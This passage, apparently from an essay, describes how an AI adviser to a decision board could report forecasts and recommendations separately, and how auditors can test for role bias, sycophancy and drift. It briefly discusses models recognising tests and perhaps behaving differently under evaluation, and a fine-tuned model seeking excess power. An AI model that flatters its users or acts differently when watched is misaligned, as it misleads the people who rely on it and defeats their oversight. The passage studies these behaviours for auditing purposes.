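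Liu and colleagues suggest that judges work through a checklist before they decide, covering the evidence for each claim, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. They haven't tested it, but there is slight evidence that it could help. Among the participants who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. For the board, the physical evidence is the test reports, which members can read for themselves, whereas the participants had only the two debaters' accounts.

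The experiment didn't compare debate with a single adviser, so it gives no reason to prefer one adviser. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate helped judges who lacked expertise or information. Another drawback of debate for a board is that two memos of equal length make a lopsided question look balanced. If nine of ten test results favor delay, the board should be told. The board therefore probably needs a short case for each option and separate forecasts from instances that aren't arguing for either.

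### A report to the board

Here is how all this might look on paper. The details are invented, apart from the figures used so far.

> *1. The question.* Should the board release the system on Friday or wait four weeks for more testing? The board's secretary wrote my instructions, and the release team and the testers both approved them. *2. What I read.* I read the test reports up to Monday and the members' notes on what an outage and a four-week wait would cost. I did not see past votes or anyone's preferred option. This report is provisional. If Thursday's final tests change it, I will send every member a correction that evening. *3. Forecasts.* Given what we know today, releasing on Friday would carry a 0.30 chance of a serious outage in the first month of use. Waiting four weeks would lower this to 0.10. A second forecaster, working separately, put the chances at 0.24 and 0.09. The forecasters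 disagree mainly over whether a fault in the login service could spread. Outages followed 11 of the 40 earlier releases of similar systems to which these forecasters gave chances between 0.20 and 0.40. *4. What the choice depends on.* On the first forecaster's figures, waiting is worth it if an outage would be more than five times as bad as the wait. On the second's, an outage would have to be nearly seven times as bad. The board judges how the two compare. *5. The case for each option.* The case for release is that two customers have planned around Friday's date, and one may leave. No fault in testing lost any data, and engineers can restore the old version within an hour. The case for delay is that the login fault stopped the whole service in three of the last ten tests. The engineers have not found its cause, so they cannot say how often customers would meet it. *6. My recommendation.*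 I recommend waiting four weeks. In my view an outage would be at least ten times as bad as the wait, because it would stop customers' work without warning. Finding the cause of the login fault could change my mind. If the board does not want to wait, it could release to 20 of the 400 customers first. Of the five copies of me that read this file, four recommended waiting and one recommended release. *7. Interests, stated by the developer.* We reward the forecasters for accuracy and the adviser for how decisions turn out. We do not reward either for the board's agreement. One model wrote parts 5 and 6, so they may share its mistakes.

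The developer sends the last part on Friday, after the vote:

> *8. Forecasts of the vote.* The chance that the board would vote to release was 0.60 before anyone read this report, and 0.45 allowing for the report's effect.

Part 1 follows the English rule that experts must disclose the substance of their instructions. A member who knows who wrote the instructions can judge whether the question was loaded. Part 2's warning and promise of a correction come from *The Ikarian Reefer*. The list of what the assistant didn't see matters as much as the list of what it did, because members can use it to see that a recommendation to delay isn't a reaction to their own views and to identify facts they may need to supply.

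The forecasts come before the arguments so that members can read the numbers before anyone interprets them. The evidence for this order is thin, and a busy member may skip straight to part 6. Keeping the report short is the best protection against that. Giving both forecasters' figures follows the English requirement to summarise the range of opinion, and the reason they disagree gives the engineers something to check before Friday. The forecasters' record, 11 outages in 40 releases, is the sort of validation the Rule 707 notes call for. It is consistent with honest forecasts in that range, though 40 cases are too few to prove that the forecasts were honest.

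Part 4 marks where the expert opinion ends. The assistant gives its own answer of ten times only in part 6, where members can see that it is a value judgement and disagree with it.

The two cases in part 5 are about the same length, and half the members should receive them in the opposite order, in case the first one has an advantage. The recommendation is in a separate part so that nobody mistakes it for evidence, which is also the reason for Model Rule 3.7. Reporting all five runs prevents anyone from picking only the one with a convenient answer. It also lets the board see that the question is fairly close, which would not be clear from a single confident memo. If members reject the wait, they can choose the smaller release instead.

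The developer writes part 7 because a model may not know how it was trained. Telling members that one model wrote both parts 5 and 6 warns them not to count the case for delay and the recommendation as two independent opinions.

Part 8 contains the sealed forecasts, which members see only after the vote. Members lose little by waiting, because the forecasts contain no information about whether the software is safe. The earlier parts don't mention the forecasts, so the report doesn't remind members of them before the vote.

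## Testing whether the two roles stay separate

A report can separate the forecasts from the recommendation even if the assistant mixed them while producing them. Board members can't detect this by reading the report, so someone has to test the assistant. An auditor can use four tests.

| Test | What the auditor does | Sign of trouble | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap | Tells copies of the assistant to argue for release, for delay or for neither on the same case, then compares their forecasts of the unadvised decision | The forecast moves towards the assigned side | The copies were forecasting what the board would do after reading their memos |
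| Lean swap | Reverses the board's lean and changes nothing else | The recommendation follows the lean, or the decision forecast doesn't | The lean carries information about the software |
| Record check | Compares past decision forecasts with the votes, separately for advised and unadvised decisions | The board releases more or less often than the forecasts implied | Luck, or a change in the board's membership |
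| Drift check | Compares the board's decisions before and after the assistant arrived | The board becomes easier to predict but its decisions turn out no better | Easier cases, or a new company rule |

The two swaps need only case files, so an auditor can run hundreds of them in a day. The auditor can run the other two tests only after real votes have taken place.

### Why each output needs its own test

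A model's errors on forecasts are a poor guide to its errors on recommendations. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the chance that something would go well, such as a student passing an exam, and separately for the chance that it wouldn't. The two answers should add up to 100, but GPT-5.4's added up to about 110 on average. In a pilot with ten scenarios, the researchers also asked how strongly the model would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, each from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4's two ratings added up to about 63. All seven models in the pilot had probability totals above 100, and six had recommendation totals below 100, ranging from 30 to 87.

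The totals can't establish that the bias reverses between the two kinds of question. Cho and Koshiyama describe it that way because they call a high total optimism and a low one caution, but a model that gives success 60 and failure 50 has the same total as one that gives success 50 and failure 60, and only the first is optimistic. Recommendations also don't have to add up to 100, since an adviser can be lukewarm about both options. The pilot does show that a model can overstate both probabilities and still be reluctant to recommend either course, so an auditor who has measured one error can't assume the other is similar.

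When a scenario stated the relevant base rate, the models repeated it and the error disappeared. This is another reason to supply the forecaster with counts of the board's past decisions.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

The auditor can start with a quick check of the forecasts alone, asking for the chance of release in one conversation and the chance of delay in another. If the answers are 0.60 and 0.50, the auditor can tell before Friday that at least one is wrong, because they add up to more than 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists more checks of this kind. For example, rewording a question shouldn't change the answer, and release this Friday can't be more likely than release by the end of the month.

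Evidence on how well models do here is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes reliably. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found many contradictions in a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. That forecaster answered each question separately, which may explain some of the difference, since a model that sees related questions together can make its probabilities consistent.

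Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model to read a group of related forecasts, with the reasoning behind each, and revise them together. This cut the contradictions by 82 to 90 percent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. An untrained language model given the job removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4 percent worse. So contradictions are a reason to distrust a forecaster, but their absence is not much of a reason to trust it. (Averaging ten runs of each question improved the score by 6.6 percent and needed no training.)

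### Role swap

The auditor takes a past case file, removes anything written after the decision, and gives it to three copies of the assistant. One argues for release, one argues for delay, and one writes a neutral summary of about the same length. Each copy then forecasts the board's vote. The forecasting question must include the condition "if the board reads nothing from you", because a copy that has just argued for delay would be right to forecast a lower chance of release if the board were going to read its argument.

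Forecasts vary from run to run, so the auditor also needs to know how large a gap appears when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a *null test*, which runs the same condition twice. Kaplan measured how often models gave safe answers and found that, across 40 versions of two models, two samples from the same version typically differed by about three percentage points. For the board, the null test means running the neutral copy twice on every file.

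The opposite problem is a forecast that barely changes when the facts do. In *Judge AI*, GPT predicted how many of 25 federal judges would uphold a ruling. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, although the versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and which outcome precedent supported. Sympathy had swayed real judges, so an accurate forecast should have changed with it. A forecaster that responds so little to the facts would easily pass a role swap. The auditor can check for this by replacing the board's minutes with those of a board that usually delays, then confirming that the forecast of release falls.

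### How many cases

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points between the copies that argue for release and those that argue for delay. The gap will differ from case to case, and a small trial suggests that these differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the number of cases:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 3² = 7.84 × 225 ÷ 9 = 196

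The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. A board that makes one decision a week produces 196 files in just under four years. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many files.

Detecting a large bias takes far fewer cases. When Prasad and Nguyen had two copies of one model debate each other, each copy gave itself a 64 percent chance of winning on average. If advocates for release and delay were just as overconfident about the board's decision, the advocate for release would put the chance of release at 64 percent and the advocate for delay would put it at 36 percent. A handful of files would be enough to detect that 28-point gap.

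The auditor can also run each file several times and average the answers. A standard deviation of 15 means a variance of 225. If 150 of that comes from randomness in the model's answers, averaging five runs per file cuts that part to 30 and the total to 105, so the auditor needs only 92 files. Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature" setting to reduce the randomness, because this can change the answers themselves.

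Answers to six rewordings of one file will resemble each other, so they are not six independent cases. Kaplan counts all the versions of a question as one. Miller gives the example of a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the margin of error.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

With enough cases, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also required a minimum gap, because significance alone would have counted almost every test as a bias. The median 2026 model was biased on six of the twelve tests with a minimum of 2 changed verdicts per 100, but on only three with a minimum of 10. The auditor should therefore choose the minimum before seeing any results, based on how large an error must be to affect what the board or its support staff do.

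A small gap in the sample doesn't prove that the true gap is small. Kaplan suggests using a 90 percent confidence interval to report the largest gap that could still be there. The auditor can then pass the assistant if the whole interval is within 3 points of zero, fail it if the whole interval is more than 3 points from zero, and otherwise call the result undecided.

Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If four independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19 percent. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public ranking were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

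### Lean swap

For the lean swap, the assistant gets the same file twice, once with a message from the chair saying that most members favour release and once with a message saying that most favour delay. The message for release should raise its decision forecast from 0.60 to 0.86, as before, and an equally reliable message for delay should lower it to 0.27.

The assistant's recommendation should stay the same whichever way the board leans. An auditor can measure this with two scores from *Advising or Convincing*, own influence and ask influence. For example, an assistant might pick delay when it has to choose without knowing the board's lean. Two other models then rate how strongly each of its memos supports delay, from −4 to +4. In that study, two such judges gave scores within one point of each other 97.7 percent of the time. The memo might score +3 when the board leans towards delay and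 −1 when it leans towards release.

- Own influence is the average: (3 + (−1)) ÷ 2 = 1.
- Ask influence is half the difference: (3 − (−1)) ÷ 2 = 2.

The board's lean therefore affected the memo twice as strongly as the assistant's own view did. A board leaning towards release received a memo that mildly favoured release. An assistant that ignored the board's lean would have an ask influence of zero.

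The assistant may have treated the board's opinion as evidence rather than tried to please the board. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates these two explanations by comparing a prompt with no opinion, one with a third party's opinion and one with the user's, on tasks such as predicting how a negotiation would end. On average, the user's opinion moved GPT-4o mini by the equivalent of going from 50 to 60 percent, but a third party's opinion moved it to 58, so most of the shift had little to do with pleasing the user. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 65 percent for the user and 57 for a third party. These are small or old models, but the method suits the board well. The auditor can attribute the board's opinion to an outside reviewer who has seen everything the members have seen, and add that the board hasn't discussed the case. Otherwise, the assistant might guess that the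 board agrees with the reviewer, and the comparison would understate the flattery.

How the user words a preference also matters. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?", but 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?". When the user said plainly that they had settled on an option, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. An auditor who tested a recent model only with "We should release, right?" might wrongly conclude that it was no longer sycophantic.

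The neutral question isn't a reliable baseline either. Models agreed 31, 48 or 71 percent of the time depending on how Parikh worded it, and this changed how resistant they appeared to "right?". Comparing sentences that differ only in which way they lean avoids this problem. The models gave one-word answers, and half the questions were matters of taste, so the effect sizes may not carry over to memos, but an auditor should still use several wordings, including tentative ones.

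### Record check

The developer should keep separate records for advised decisions and for those in which a random draw withheld the assistant's advice. After four years of weekly decisions, the board will have made about 180 advised decisions and 20 unadvised ones. A combined record could hide large errors in the unadvised forecasts. If all 20 were 30 points too high and the advised forecasts were right, the average error over all 200 would be only 3 points.

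Even separate records will show only large errors. By the same standards as the role swap, when the true chance is near 0.60, 180 decisions can reveal an average error as small as about 10 percentage points, and 20 decisions can reveal one as small as about 31.

A record of accurate forecasts also doesn't prove that the assistant only predicts, because, as Perdomo points out, a forecaster that influences outcomes can look like one that predicts them very well without affecting them.

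### Drift check

The drift check tests for this kind of influence without using the assistant's forecasts. The auditor takes decisions from before and after the assistant arrived and groups cases that would have looked alike in advance, such as those with clean test reports in one group and those with worrying reports in another. If the board releases in a share *m* of a group's cases, the unpredictability of its decisions in that group is *m*(1 − *m*), which ranges from 0 to 0.25.

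Good advice also lowers this measure of the board's unpredictability, because members who understand a case tend to agree on the better option. Their decisions should then improve too, so a fall in unpredictability is a problem only if results don't improve. The auditor should measure results on a scale fixed in advance, such as the ten-point scale used to reward the adviser.

Easier cases or a new company rule could also make decisions more predictable, so the auditor can check the unadvised decisions from the same period. If those became just as predictable, the assistant may not be the cause. It still could be, though, since members could carry habits from advised weeks into unadvised ones.

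### What the tests can miss

Models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time. For each of three large developers, the newest model was better at this than its older ones. The study measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they then behave differently. An assistant that did behave differently could forecast neutrally for an auditor but not for the board.

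The best way to keep the model from recognising a test is to run the test on live cases. Each week, the developer can give the real file to extra copies with different roles and withhold their answers from the board. Those copies receive the same kind of request as the copy whose memo the board reads, so they have little evidence that they are being tested. Live testing is harder for the lean swap, because the minutes may contradict a false message from the chair, so the auditor has to edit every trace of the real lean.

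The auditor should also test the assistant with the settings the board uses. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, then tested whether the model would seek more resources or power than it needed. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it did about as well as a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, it gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often. A developer who later shortens the assistant's reasoning to save money would need to repeat the audit.

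A board may also get a new chair and several new members over four years, which makes its early votes weak evidence of how the current members decide. Restarting the records after each big change solves that problem but leaves even fewer decisions. The role swap is less affected because it compares forecasts with each other, not with votes.

### A worked audit

This example audit uses invented data. A review board makes one decision a week and has had an AI assistant for two years. For each decision, the assistant writes a memo and then, in the same conversation, forecasts what the board would decide without its advice and what it would decide with it. In 10 of the 100 decisions made over those two years, chosen at random, the board did not see the assistant's work. The auditor collects the files for those 100 decisions and for 100 from the two years before the assistant arrived, discards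 four incomplete files, and sets the pass marks before running any tests.

The auditor begins with the controls for the role swap, which show that the forecasts are stable across repeated runs and respond to important changes in the input. Two runs of the neutral copy differ by an average of 0.3 points. Replacing the minutes with those of a board that usually delays lowers the average forecast of release from 0.60 to 0.35.

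| Test | Result | 90% interval | Pass mark | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap | Forecasts of 0.63 when arguing for release and 0.57 when arguing for delay, a gap of 6 points | 4.2 to 7.8 | 3 points | Fail |
| Lean swap | Ask influence of 0.6 for the board's lean and 0.5 for an outside reviewer's, a difference of 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 | Pass |
| Record, advised | Average forecast 0.68; the board released in 62 of 90, or 1 point more often | −7 to 9 | 10 points | Pass |
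| Record, unadvised | Average forecast 0.60; the board released in 5 of 10, or 10 points less often | −36 to 16 | 10 points | Undecided |
| Drift | Unpredictability fell from 0.204 to 0.174, by about 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | 0.05 | Undecided |

To rule out an innocent cause for the role swap's results, the auditor reads the 20 explanations with the largest gaps. All of them are about the unadvised decision, as instructed, but most give reasons why the board should delay or release rather than why it would, which is role-induced bias. The auditor could not have found this bias from the records, because ten unadvised decisions are far too few to show an error of a few points.

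In the lean swap, the decision forecast moved from 0.30 to 0.82, as it should. The recommendation also moved a little, but almost as much for the reviewer as for the board, so flattery explains very little of that shift. The assistant still gives some weight to opinions given without reasons, and the auditor suggests that it ask for the reasons.

The drift check compares the board's earlier decisions with its advised ones. The board used to release in 45 of 60 cases with clean reports (75%) and 14 of 40 with worrying ones (35%). In the advised decisions, it released in 46 of 54 cases with clean reports (85%) and 16 of 36 with worrying ones (44%). Results averaged 8.1 out of 10 before and 8.0 after. It would be worrying if the board were releasing more readily and doing no better, but luck alone could easily produce a change of this size. The ten unadvised decisions are too few for a useful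 comparison.

The developer responds to the failed test by moving the forecasts to a separate instance that never sees the memo or the assigned role. The auditor repeats the role swap on the same 196 files. The gap is now 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.2, which passes. The auditor then writes to the board:

> *Verdict.* The assistant may continue to write recommendations. We advise against relying on its past forecasts of unadvised decisions, which shifted by about six points depending on which side it had argued. The new forecaster does not have this problem, and you may use it for a year. We cannot yet say whether its forecasts of unadvised decisions are accurate, or whether the assistant has made you more inclined to release. We recommend that you keep withholding the assistant's advice in one decision in ten and repeat all four tests next year, or sooner if the developer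 changes the model.
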